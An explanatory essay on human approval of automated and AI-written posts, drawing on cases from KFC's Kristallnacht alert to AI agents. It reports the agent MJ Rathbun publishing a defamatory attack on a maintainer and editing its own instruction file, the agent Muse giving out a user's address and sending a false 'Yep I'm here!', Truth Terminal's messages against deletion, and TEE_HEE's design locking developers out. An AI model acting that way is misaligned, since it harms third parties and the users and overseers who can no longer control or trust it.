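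SocialValet, whose software writes posts for very small businesses, suggests that customers may prefer to spend time on client work, or may want posts to continue while they are away. Omnovo tells customers that a post that is "80% right" and on time beats one they agonise over for a week. That is reasonable advice about style, but an invitation that is mostly right can still give the wrong date.

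The case for skipping review depends on whether the software can identify routine posts. One method is to sort posts by destination or submitter. Yext, for example, lets a business send all Facebook posts to one approver. Such rules are easy to understand and hard for a model to get around, but they apply regardless of the post's content.

Another method is to look for risky content. Omnovo always requires a person to approve replies to one- and two-star reviews, anything that mentions pricing changes, and posts that its checks flag for compliance-sensitive language. At the aquarium, these rules might well stop a fake offer of half-price tickets. They would probably miss "Scientists have proved that octopuses dream", which contains no price, complaint or legal language. With this method, a person can catch a silent error only if the software first flags the post as risky.

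Whether a post needs approval can also depend on the agent's record. Postly's *Auto Post Review and Approval Modes* describes a mode in which the user approves the first outputs before automation begins. SocialValet recommends waiting until several weeks of posts have rarely needed major edits, then turning on automatic approval for one platform at a time. In Rodrigue's article, Lily Tewolde, a product manager at Mela AI, wants people to approve anything hard to undo, at least until there is "enough history to trust the pattern".

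Collecting enough history can take a long time. If each post independently has a probability *p* of containing a serious error, the probability of *n* clean posts in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At three posts a week, the aquarium publishes about 13 a month. An agent that makes a serious error in one post in ten would still have a 25% chance of a month of clean posts (0.9<sup>13</sup>). To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a hundred, the aquarium would need about 300 clean posts in a row, or nearly two years of posting. These figures also assume that the reviewer notices every error. If she misses some, the agent will look more reliable than it is.

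According to its guide, Omnovo's switch after 30 days depends on the plan and the time passed, and doesn't require a good record. SocialValet's advice is better, since the customer at least has to look at how much editing the posts needed. But good posts about opening hours are little evidence of how the agent will handle its first article on animal research.

A safer rule would be to publish a post without approval only if ordinary code can check every fact in it. For example, the aquarium could automatically publish a weekly post that fills a fixed template with opening hours from its own calendar, and send anything based on an outside article to the curator. This would save less time than automatically publishing forty-five posts out of fifty, but the curator would see the octopus post before it went out.

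## KFC Germany and other scheduled messages that went out on the wrong day

A post that software builds from a calendar and a template, like the aquarium's opening hours, can be accurate and still be a terrible idea. On Wednesday 9 November 2022, KFC Germany sent its app users a notification that began "It's memorial day for Kristallnacht!" It went on, in the translation in the BBC's *KFC apologises after German Kristallnacht promotion*, "Treat yourself with more tender cheese on your crispy chicken." The day was the 84th anniversary of Kristallnacht, when Nazis attacked Jews across Germany and Austria. The attackers killed at least 91 people, vandalised 7,500 Jewish businesses and burned more than 1,400 synagogues, according to the Associated Press's *KFC Apologizes for App Alert Urging Orders for Kristallnacht*.

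### From a calendar entry to a chicken advert

About an hour later, KFC sent a second notification that apologised and blamed "an error in our system", according to DW's *KFC 'very sorry' for Germany's Reichspogromnacht promotion* (2022). By the next day, the company had explained that it used a "semi-automated content creation process linked to calendars that include national observances", and that a "non-approved notification" went out because its "internal review process was not properly followed". KFC also suspended its app messages while it examined its procedures.

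*KFC blames bot for chicken promotion* (Taylor, 2022) describes software that detects holidays and other significant days and writes marketing messages to match. KFC hasn't published the details, but the software probably found 9 November listed in its calendar as a day of remembrance and treated it as an occasion for a message. It probably then joined the name of the day to an offer of chicken with cheese and sent the result without the human review it should have had. The message reads like a stock sales line with the name of the day added to the front.

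This was a push notification, not a social-media post, and it came from conventional automation, not an AI agent, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A current language model would almost certainly recognise Kristallnacht and decline to write a promotion for it. But agent pipelines also turn calendar entries into posts. Birdeye's agent, for one, takes ideas for posts from a holiday calendar, and a model can't recognise a date that matters only locally. Suppose the aquarium's agent finds World Ocean Day in its calendar and writes "Come and make a splash with us today!" If a ferry sank outside the harbour on that date ten years ago, anyone who lives in the town would delete the post at once, but the model may never have read about the sinking.

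KFC's statement leaves open whether a reviewer forgot to look or a colleague sent the message without waiting for a review. Either way, staff could send a message that nobody had approved, so the review was probably a rule they were expected to follow, not one the software enforced. A better reviewer would have made no difference, because the message named Kristallnacht in its first line and practically any German adult who read it would have stopped it.

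Checking the facts wouldn't have helped either, because 9 November is the memorial day. Before software publishes from a template without approval, someone should check that the template makes sense with every entry that could fill it. A list of national observances fails this check, though opening hours pass easily.

### Posts that were harmless when someone scheduled them

KFC's message was already wrong when the software wrote it, so a reviewer could have rejected it weeks ahead. A scheduled message from the British supermarket Tesco became inappropriate because of news that broke in January 2013. On the 15th, Ireland's food safety authority revealed that it had found horse DNA in beefburgers sold by Tesco and other shops. Farmers Weekly's *Tesco apologises for scandal over horsemeat* reported that Tesco ran full-page apologies in national newspapers on the 17th. At around eleven that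 night, Tesco's customer-care account tweeted, "It's sleepy time so we're off to hit the hay!"

*Tesco apologises for ‘hit the hay tweet’* (Faull, 2013) reports that the tweet received more than 2,700 retweets. Tesco told its critics that the tweet "was scheduled before we knew of the current situation", and a spokeswoman told the trade magazine The Grocer that it was "pre-programmed". A reviewer who approved the tweet before the 15th would have been right to do so, because there was nothing wrong with it at the time.

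Tesco's reply explains how the tweet got into the queue, but not why it was still there two days after the news. Tesco had plenty of warning. Marketing Week's *Tesco apologises for horse meat row in ads* cites figures from the polling company YouGov showing that the negative share of Twitter comments about Tesco rose from 19% on 14 January to 33% on the 16th. Holt, in *Horse-meat-selling Tesco apologizes for tweeting horse puns*, concluded that nobody had bothered to take a second look at the scheduled tweets. That seems likely, though a second look might not have been enough. "Hit the hay" is such a common phrase that a reader can easily miss the link to horses, and a cheerful good-night message is the kind of routine post that a company might let through without review.

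A scheduled post can become inappropriate with little warning. In July 2026, holiday photos captioned "lake life" appeared on Kim Kardashian's Instagram account within the same hour as her mother announced the death of Kardashian's grandmother, according to Willix, in *Kim Kardashian responds after posting holiday pics following grandmother’s death*. Kardashian explained that the post "was scheduled a few days ago, before we lost MJ". Film News' *Kim Kardashian defends posting vacation photos following grandmother's death* adds that her social media team had scheduled it, and that she had spent the past week with her mother and grandmother. She was best placed to know that the photos would look wrong, but she had far more important things to think about than a posting queue. Her team could have stopped the post only if somebody had told them about the death.

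On 12 June 2025, the Indian newspaper Mid-Day carried a front-page advert for KidZania, a chain of children's theme parks, showing an Air India plane emerging from the side of a building. Hours later, an Air India flight crashed in Ahmedabad. KidZania told NDTV that it had submitted the advert well in advance for a summer campaign. The paper was already on sale when the plane crashed, so no check before publication could have caught the problem. KidZania could only pause the promotion, which The Week's *‘Uncanny resemblance’* (2025) reported it did. If the picture had been scheduled to go out that evening instead, there would have been time to stop it.

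### How long an approved post can wait

The longer a post waits after approval, the more likely something is to happen that spoils it. Arcade.dev suggests queuing 50 posts and going on holiday, which creates a very long wait even though the feed contains only "content you've already approved".

If the aquarium's curator does this and the software publishes her 50 posts at the usual three a week, the last one goes out more than 16 weeks after she approves it. When *n* posts are approved at once and the software publishes *r* of them a week, starting immediately, their waiting times add up to *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*r*) weeks, or about 408 weeks for her 50 posts. If she instead approved three posts at the start of each week, she would read the same 50 posts, but their total wait would be about 16 weeks, a twenty-fifth as long.

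Suppose each waiting post has a one in 200 chance per week (an invented figure) of becoming unsuitable because an animal dies, a talk is moved or the news gives a phrase a new meaning. The curator should then expect about two unsuitable posts from the single large batch. With weekly approval, she would have less than a one in ten chance of publishing one.

Approving all the scheduled posts in one sitting means the curator only has to do the job once. This would suit a series of facts about octopus anatomy, which will still be true months later. It works poorly for invitations, news and posts that name a particular animal, because these can go out of date before they are published.

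### What would have stopped these messages

The table applies four remedies to the three cases in which a check before publication could have helped.

| Remedy | KFC, 2022 | Tesco, 2013 | Kardashian, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval that expires | No, since nobody had approved the message | Only if the approval was older than the limit | Only with a limit of a day or two |
| Second check just before publication | Yes, if the software enforced it | Quite possibly, if the reviewer had the scandal in mind | Only if the reviewer knew about the family's situation |
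| Blocked dates | Yes | No | No |
| Switch that pauses everything | No, because nobody knew that anything was wrong | Yes, at any time in the two days after the news | Yes, if somebody had told the team in time |

An approval can have an expiry date, after which the software holds the post until someone approves it again. This differs from the time limits described earlier, which apply to requests that nobody has answered. The right period depends on the post. "Octopuses have three hearts" could stay approved for a year, but approval for "Come and meet our octopus" should lapse within a day or two, and no approval should outlast the event that the post advertises.

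An expiry date doesn't account for what has happened since a post was approved. Kardashian's post was only a few days old, so it would have passed a one-week limit. Short limits also create a lot of work. With a one-week limit, all but the first few of the curator's 50 posts would come back to her for a second reading, and she might well approve them in bulk because she remembers reading them. She would do better to approve three a week from the start.

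A second check, on the day of publication, needs to cover only whether the post is still true and whether it suits the day. This would take the aquarium a few minutes a week. It works best if the reviewer has the day's news and the latest events calendar open beside the queue, because nothing in the text of Tesco's tweet showed what had changed. If nobody makes the check, the software should hold the post.

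A language model could help by comparing the queue with the news every hour. A good model would probably notice the connection between a report about horse meat and a tweet about hay, perhaps more reliably than a tired employee would. It should be able to hold posts but not release or rewrite them, so that its mistakes cause delays rather than new errors. It would still miss anything that isn't public yet, such as a death the family hasn't announced.

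Blocking specific dates closely fits the KFC case because the anniversary falls on the same day every year and code can compare two dates without any judgement. The date was already in KFC's calendar, but the calendar apparently had no label for days unsuitable for promotions.

A company could list the days on which it will never advertise, but anyone compiling such a list is bound to forget some. It is safer to list the days that the software may use for promotions and have it ignore the rest. If a new day of remembrance then appears in the calendar, the software writes nothing, and the company loses at most one promotion. The aquarium's World Ocean Day post shows the limit of this approach, since that day would surely be on the approved list and somebody would have to add the ferry accident by hand.

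Automatic blocks can also fail. In February 2026, Google sent some users of its news app an alert about the BAFTA film awards that contained a racial slur, which an audience member with Tourette syndrome had shouted involuntarily. *Google apologises after racist slur appears in BAFTA news push notification* (Arora, 2026) reports that Google's system had picked up the word from news coverage. Dagens' *Google apologizes after BAFTAs news alert included racial slur* quotes the company as saying that AI was not involved and that its safety filters "did not properly trigger". A company that relies on blocked dates should test them, for example by trying to schedule a dummy advert for 9 November on a private account.

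KFC and KidZania both paused their messages after the damage. Tesco could have done so beforehand, without anyone having to spot the pun. A pause switch is useful because the person using it only has to know that something bad has happened, not which of the waiting posts it affects.

The switch has to stop every queue, though. In January 2013, Tesco's customer-care account carried on with its usual schedule while the company was apologising in the newspapers. Switching off an agent also doesn't stop posts it has already handed to a scheduling service such as Buffer, so the switch has to stop that service as well.

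Pausing the queue should still leave staff free to type replies, because customers who have just read about horse meat will have questions. If an aquarium pauses its queue for four days after its octopus dies, the software shouldn't publish all the overdue posts at once when the pause ends. It should return them to the curator, who can delete any that invite visitors to meet the octopus.

Anyone on the team should be able to pause the queue without asking permission, since a needless pause only delays a few posts. A curator who schedules 50 posts and goes on holiday should at least make sure a colleague has the login and knows how to pause the queue.

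## Truth Terminal and MJ Rathbun: agents with and without an approving owner

The aquarium's curator has a director who would hear about a bad post, and colleagues who can pause the queue. Many agent-run accounts have only an owner, who sets up the agent, decides how much of its output to read, and answers to no boss. Andy Ayrey chooses the posts for Truth Terminal, his AI account on X. The anonymous owner of MJ Rathbun, an agent that published an attack on a software maintainer in February 2026, claims not to have read it before it went out.

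### How Ayrey chooses what Truth Terminal posts

Truth Terminal runs on a version of Llama, a language model that anyone can download and modify. Agnew writes in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* that Ayrey trained it further through conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, using only about 500 megabytes of data.

Ayrey has much more influence over the text than the reviewer of LangChain's agent, who gets one draft to accept, edit or reject. A language model can continue the same text in many ways. Ayrey looks through several continuations, or branches, picks out the interesting parts and has the model carry on from there. He describes this as working his way "down into branches of novelty". Someone who picks one of three continuations at each of five points reads fifteen fragments and selects one of 243 possible texts (3<sup>5</sup>) without writing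 any of it.

Ayrey's description of the model suggests why a person might want to screen its output before the public sees it. He told Agnew that it talks like a teenage boy but "reasons like a toddler". Early on, it produced messages about not wanting to be deleted, and some of its output was so personal and disturbing that he expected to lose a week's sleep. Ayrey knew what he had built and could close the window, but a stranger on X who received the same message might not know how to interpret it.

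He isn't a detached reviewer, though. He also said the model's humour had persuaded him "to take actions on its behalf". A reviewer who finds an account very funny may well approve a post because it is funny and think less about what it might lead people to do.

It seems fair to call Ayrey a co-author of the Truth Terminal account, even if no single joke is his. He doesn't write the sentences and often can't predict them, but he shaped the model that produces them and chooses among its outputs. A photographer who takes a hundred pictures and exhibits one is surely the author of the exhibition. Ayrey himself is unsure whether the "agent" is the model, the ideas it spreads or the whole arrangement, including him. Whether or not he counts as an author, he is responsible for publishing a post, just as a newspaper editor is responsible for printing a letter that somebody else wrote.

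### A reviewer with money at stake

In 2024, Truth Terminal became famous for promoting a cryptocurrency. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* traces this to an experiment in which two Claude chatbots imagined a religion based on Goatse, an obscene internet meme, after which Truth Terminal kept returning to the subject. Traders responded to its posts by creating a coin called Goatseus Maximus ($GOAT). Its price rose so much that, according to Agnew, the coins allocated to the account were worth over a million dollars.

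Ayrey had let these posts through. He was choosing for novelty, and they were excellent by that standard. A fact-checker might not have stopped them either, because a joke about a coin needn't contain a false statement. People who bought the coin near its peak were the most likely to lose money, and the approval process included no check on their behalf.

Some of these buyers may have believed that the machine they were backing acted alone. Daily Dot cast doubt on that story in October 2024, when it reported that the account's wallet held nearly half a million dollars donated by coin traders. The investor Marc Andreessen had separately given just over $50,000 in Bitcoin that July.

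Ayrey may have had a financial interest in the coin. IQ.wiki (2024), a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, cites a report that he disclosed holdings of $GOAT. It also says he planned to publish an explanation of the project to discourage excessive speculation. The disclosure is to his credit. None of these accounts shows that he picked posts to raise the price, but followers couldn't have told if he had.

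Suppose a model mentions a coin in one of every twenty outputs. If the owner publishes whatever comes out, 5% of the posts will mention it. If the owner instead reads twenty outputs for each post and picks one that mentions the coin whenever there is one, about 64% of the posts will mention it (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>). The feed would make the model look obsessed with the coin, although the model had not changed and the owner had written nothing. The figures are invented, but the effect doesn't depend much on them.

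An ordinary business can have the same problem in a milder form. If the aquarium pays its curator a bonus for every ticket sold, she has a reason not to correct "Scientists have proved that octopuses dream", because it will probably bring in more visitors than "Octopuses may dream". Even an honest curator might check a little less carefully when a mistake is good for sales. A second reviewer without a bonus would help, at least for posts that advertise something.

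Withdrawals from Truth Terminal's wallet apparently get this kind of second check. All Global News' *Truth Terminal* reports that they need approval from both Ayrey and a group called the Truth Terminal council. It would make sense for someone outside the project to approve posts about coins too, because a post can move far more money than a withdrawal, and most of that money belongs to strangers.

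### Nous Research's attempt to remove the human

Nous Research, an AI company, objected to Truth Terminal having a human reviewer at all. It argued that as long as a person posts the model's output by hand, nobody else can tell whether the AI or the person is in charge. The company called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. A promise not to interfere doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who knows the password could break it undetected.

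Nous Research and its partners at Teleport and Flashbots therefore built TEE_HEE, an agent on X whose developers couldn't log in to its account. It ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The handover worked as follows:

1. The developers gave the sealed program the login details of an email account that had no recovery options.
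2. The program changed the email password to one that it generated itself and never revealed.
3. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email address.
4. It removed any phone number and connected apps from the X account and ended all other sessions, so that nobody could get back in.
5. It obtained a token that let it post directly, and from then on it posted every 30 minutes.

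The hardware also issued a signed certificate identifying the exact program and the X account. Anyone could compare the certificate with the published code to check that the developers hadn't replaced the program.

After seven days, the program would reveal the password to the developers. At one post every half hour, the agent could publish 336 posts before they could delete any. The developers could cut the power at any time, but this would only stop new posts, and it might make the old ones harder to remove if the password were lost with the machine's memory. X could still act against the account, which has to comply with X's automation policy.

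The seal shows that nobody with the password was choosing the best posts or quietly deleting the worst. It proves less about the AI's independence than Nous Research's language implies, because people still chose the model, the instructions and the posting schedule. The text also came from a model running on an outside service, OpenRouter, which the developers admitted they had to trust.

Nous Research is right on the narrow point that Truth Terminal's posts are poor evidence of what the model would do alone, because nobody sees the outputs Ayrey rejected. This matters to someone studying how a model behaves, but it is no argument against approval for an account that exists to inform or entertain people. An owner who wants to keep approving posts and be honest about the machine's role could state how many outputs the model produced for each post, which would give followers some idea of how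 much the person had contributed.

### MJ Rathbun's 59 hours

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib on the code-sharing site GitHub. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, notes that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and answered a request labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent behind the account called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw. It replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice.

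The post was about 1,100 words long. Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, part of a series on his blog, The Shamblog. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in and an apology later in the same period, but the attack stayed online. Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented.

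Changes to matplotlib need a maintainer's consent, so the agent had to wait for Shambaugh to approve a few lines of code that might have made some charts draw slightly faster. It needed nobody's consent to publish an attack that named him and contained factual errors, because it had its own public website.

About a week later, the operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies. The isolation protected the operator's personal files from the agent, but it didn't protect people the agent might write about. Because the agent used several companies' models, no single AI company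 could see everything it did.

A later post on The Shamblog reproduces the operator's account of supervising the agent. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator wrote of the attack, "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it only to "act more professional".

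The operator had told the agent to blog often so that they could read about its work there and receive fewer messages. Because they monitored the agent through a public website, they could see what it had written only once everyone else could too. A private log would have given the operator the same information and kept the attack unpublished until somebody decided what to do with it.

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. Rathbun's included "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It also had one rule against being an "asshole", which the attack plainly broke. No code checked the finished post against this rule.

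The agent could also rewrite the file. It was supposed to tell the operator when it did, but the operator doesn't know when the line "Don't stand down" first appeared. An owner who wants to keep control of an agent's instructions should therefore require approval for changes to them as well as for posts. Such changes ought to be rare, so reviewing them takes little effort, and one bad line can affect hundreds of later drafts.

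### Did a person direct the attack?

Shambaugh, the target of the attack, estimates a 75% probability that the agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval. He gives 20% to the possibility that the operator ordered it, or expected it and approved it, and 5% to a person pretending to be an AI. These are only his estimates, but he set out the evidence on each side with some care.

The activity log is strong evidence against the 5% case. No one person works at regular intervals for 59 hours, and Shambaugh thinks the research and long posts came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand. The log is much weaker evidence on whether the operator gave an order. The operator could send messages throughout, and a single one, such as "hit back at him", would not have appeared on GitHub.

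Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. The personality file that the operator published matches one on the agent's blog, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but the operator could post to that blog. The agent wrote in a comment that its operator had not told it to stop arguing with maintainers until after the incident. It also claimed in that comment to have deployed itself, so Shambaugh sensibly gives the comment little weight.

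Motive doesn't settle the question either. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if its operator was trolling. But the operator stayed silent for six days and left the agent running. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading on Hacker News, so the attention could be profitable, though Shambaugh thinks the coin's creator was more likely an opportunistic outsider. He also cites a Tsinghua University study that estimated that humans posing as agents were responsible for 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

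Whether the operator ordered the attack matters a great deal for what an approval gate could have done. If the operator did order it, a gate would have sent the draft to the person who wanted it published. Shambaugh is right that easily produced, personalised harassment is dangerous whoever starts it, but argues from this that the question matters less than people think.

If the agent acted alone, an approval gate would have helped only if the operator had read the draft and refused it. Assuming an even chance of that, and using Shambaugh's 75% odds that the agent acted alone, a gate would have prevented the attack with a probability of 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38%. That may be too high, because the operator had told the agent not to ask about replies and didn't take the attack down after seeing the reaction. Still, some people who can't be bothered to supervise an agent would hesitate to approve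 1,100 hostile words about a named stranger.

An approval gate would also have needed careful placement, because the agent used the same GitHub command-line tool to propose code, comment on other people's projects and update its blog. Requiring approval for every use of the tool would have sent the operator too many requests and defeated the purpose of the experiment. Requiring it only for changes to the blog would have caught the attack, but not the same accusations in a comment under Shambaugh's decision. A better rule would be to require approval for any public text that criticises a named person. A model would have to identify the criticism and would sometimes be wrong, but the operator could dismiss a false alarm in a minute.

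The owner is a natural reviewer because they can change the agent and usually have the most to lose. Rathbun's operator had very little to lose because they were anonymous and their files were safe on another machine. The person whose reputation was at risk had no say. Shambaugh wants platforms to be able to trace agents to their operators, which would make owners' approval a better safeguard, since people read more carefully when their own name is attached.

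### Meta's forum agent

In March 2026, an engineer's agent posted wrong advice on Meta's staff forum, though the engineer had not wanted to publish anything. The Information reported that the question came from another employee, and the engineer presumably expected to read the agent's analysis before deciding whether to reply.

The mistake was in one sense smaller than Rathbun's, since only Meta's staff could read the post. But a colleague acted on the post, and data was exposed as a result. Landes reports in *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident* that Meta classed the exposure as a SEV1, a label for serious incidents. Futurism's *Panic Stations* compares the incident to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person.

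Meta's assurance that nobody mishandled user data is compatible with this, because people can have access to data without misusing it. Its other defence, that further checks would have prevented the incident, is partly fair, because anyone about to change who can see sensitive data should check the advice first. But the answer was posted on the forum before the person best placed to review it had done so, and the reader may have assumed that a colleague who passes on an answer has read it. Without an approval step, whoever reads the post has to review it, and may not know that nobody has done so yet.

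Meta could also have given the agent no way to post, as Optimizely does with its post-writing agent.

### Muse and the keyboard sale

In September 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can carry out everyday tasks. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse asks for approval before sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving by reflex.

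Later that month Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. TechRadar's *You gotta never do that again* recounts that Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. The buyer drove half an hour to get there, and at 9:27 p.m. an automatic reply from Robb's account told him, "Yep I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about the pickup. Muse informed Robb only after the buyer had waited and left angry.

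Robb could have caught all of these errors, because he knew what the keyboard was worth, whether he wanted a stranger to have his address, and whether he was at home. Unlike Rathbun's operator, he also had good reason to care. Nobody else, including the buyer, could tell from the message "Yep I'm here!" that it was false, but Robb would have known immediately.

Asking Robb about every message would have been tiresome and might have led to the reflexive approvals that Meta's executives feared. But a sale like this involves only a few decisions that are hard to reverse. Muse could have haggled freely and asked for his approval once, before it agreed to a price and pickup and gave out the address. If Robb hadn't answered, the buyer would have waited for a reply at home instead of outside Robb's building at night.

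The two-level system depends on sorting actions correctly, and messages to buyers are hard to sort. "Does it come with a cable?" and "What's your address?" both call for a short reply through the same messaging function. If permission covers the whole function, a user who lets the agent answer the first question also lets it answer the second. Checking the content of each message would work better. For a home address, the check could be very simple, since ordinary code can search an outgoing message for the street name.

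Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong, according to *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026). In November, Meta said in *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) that Muse needs the user's approval for every purchase, but that users can let it do other tasks without asking. The purchase rule would protect someone buying a keyboard, but a seller can apparently still give Muse standing permission for every action that went wrong in Robb's sale.

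### Telling an agent to ask first

After the incident, Robb told Muse, "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me." Muse said he was right and apologized. Most people would give a human assistant the same kind of instruction, and it may work most of the time. But Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent lost a similar instruction and deleted her inbox, relied on the same method, and inexperience with AI can hardly explain why.

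An agent's apology is not evidence that anything has changed. The model generates it like any other text, and the messaging function works as it did before. Muse may well store Robb's instruction in its memory, which would make it less likely to disappear than Yue's. Even then, the model has to retrieve the instruction at the right moment and recognise that "Sure, come by at nine" counts as agreeing to a pickup.

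Meta offers something closer to an enforced gate. It describes a separate security agent that checks Muse's actions and outgoing information against the permissions the user has granted. A second program therefore helps enforce a restriction entered in the settings, whereas an instruction typed into the chat may depend entirely on Muse following it. If the security agent is itself a language model, it can also make mistakes, but a long conversation with a buyer shouldn't make it lose track of the user's settings.

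Robb could also have kept his address from Muse, at least where the connected accounts allowed it, and sent it to the buyer himself after agreeing to the sale, since an agent needs very little access to sell one keyboard. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like handing someone your keys and a to-do list, and that the risk depends on which keys you hand over.

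## The National Weather Service, CNET and Ars Technica: errors that people let through

On Saturday 3 January 2026, the US National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast covering Camas Prairie, in Idaho. The office had used AI to make the map, so somebody there presumably had a chance to check the forecast before posting it. The map gave a place called Orangeotild a 10% chance of high winds and showed that Whata Bod, just to the south, would escape the stronger gusts, but neither town exists.

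### Who looked at the map

Mellen, in *‘Whata Bod’*, reported for the Washington Post that several other places on the map didn't exist either, and that the inaccurate post came down on Monday, the day the newspaper asked about it. A spokeswoman said that a local office had used AI to create a base map, which "inadvertently displayed illegible city names", and that the office had quickly corrected it. But "Whata Bod" is legible and could pass for a town, and the correction came too late to be useful because the forecast was for Saturday's wind. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* adds that the replacement map also looked AI-generated, though it had fewer errors.

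The agency told reporters that it rarely uses AI for public material but doesn't forbid it. On 25 November, its office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had posted a wind map with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini in the corner. The agency didn't confirm that AI had made this map, which was still online when Gizmodo wrote about Missoula's, so nobody seems to have treated it as a warning.

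No public account establishes who reviewed the Missoula map, or whether anyone did. OECD's *AI-Generated Weather Maps Invent Fake Idaho Towns, Raising Trust Concerns* (2026), a machine-written entry in a register of AI incidents, refers to "unsupervised AI", but the news reports don't establish that the AI was unsupervised. The National Weather Service's policy directive *Social Media* (2023) makes local offices responsible for their own content and treats posting as "a routine shift duty". It requires posts to be scientifically accurate but does not require a second person to approve them. Headquarters can make an office remove a post, but only in extreme circumstances and after the public has seen it. Under these rules, a forecaster on shift may well have made the map, glanced at it and posted it alone.

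Anyone who did look at the map could have become suspicious from the place names alone. But a forecaster checking a wind forecast looks at the wind, and place names on a weather map are normally right because they come from a database. With AI, the names could be wrong even though the map looked the same. Claire Wardle, who studies misinformation at Cornell University, told Mellen that people without training in checking place names and logos won't realise they are making a mistake. That is plausible, although even trained people have to remember on every shift to check something that used to be reliable.

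Chris Gloninger, a former broadcast meteorologist, doubted that the National Weather Service would use generative AI for a forecast that affected public safety. He may be right, but the agency had not banned it.

### CNET's editors and the saver who earned $10,300

Editors at news sites normally read drafts before publication, and many sites publish their corrections, so newsrooms leave more evidence about approval than social-media teams do. One of the fullest records comes from CNET, an American technology site that also covers personal finance. Between November 2022 and January 2023 it published 77 articles drafted with its own AI program, about 1% of its output in that period, according to CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*. Connie Guglielmo, the editor-in-chief, had assured readers that an editor who knew the subject "reviewed, fact-checked and edited" each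 article (quoted in InsideHook's *CNET’s AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes*). She later said that editors had also written the outlines and expanded the drafts.

After Futurism reported errors in one article in January 2023, CNET audited the rest. Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles* reports that 41 of the 77 articles, or 53%, needed corrections. Guglielmo described only a small number of these as substantial. Other articles had transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague wording. A current model would rarely make such basic mistakes, but the case still shows that editors can fail to catch them.

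The best-known error was in an explainer on compound interest. It said that a saver who put $10,000 into an account paying 3% a year would earn $10,300 after one year. The saver would earn $300, bringing the balance to $10,300. An editor who checked the figure by multiplying 10,000 by 1.03 would have got 10,300 and let the sentence through. To catch the error, the editor had to calculate the interest rather than the balance.

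Another correction ran to more than 160 words, by The Desk's count, and changed "APR" to "APY" in places. Annual percentage yield (APY) includes compounding within the year, while annual percentage rate (APR) does not. If *r* is the yearly rate and the bank adds interest *n* times a year, the yield is (1 + *r*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup> − 1. At 3% with monthly compounding, the yield is 3.04%. The two figures are so close at ordinary savings rates that an editor could check the number and miss the wrong label. At 12% the yield is 12.68%, a wide enough gap for the mistake to cost somebody money.

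CNET also replaced phrases that were "not entirely original". An editor can't find copying just by reading, because a copied sentence looks like any other. CNET had plagiarism-checking software, but according to the company, either the editor hadn't used it properly or it had missed the copied text. CNET could have set its publishing system to run the check automatically and block any article without a result.

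The company told Vice that "humans make mistakes, too", which is true but doesn't explain why there were so many. Together, the editors handled only one or two of these articles per working day, so the workload doesn't obviously explain the mistakes either. They may have read the drafts as they would a competent colleague's, looking for clumsy sentences and trusting the calculations.

Assurances of human review have become common since then. The Weather Service paper *Office of Modeling and Development (OMD) AI/ML Modeling Strategy (2026-2031)* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2026) states that people reviewed everything AI contributed to it. Cleveland.com, a local news site, hired someone to fact-check articles that AI writes from its reporters' material, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). In September 2026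 the site put a reporter's name on a story she had neither written nor read, while she was on her honeymoon. The story is now credited to a desk, and the site promises that staff review and edit that desk's AI-assisted work. An organisation can make such a promise in good faith and still not know how many errors its reviewers miss.

### Ars Technica's invented quotations

On Friday 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. It attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. One fabricated quotation warned that the line between human intent and machine output would "grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* found no such sentence on the blog. Ars Technica took the article down, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised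 that Sunday.

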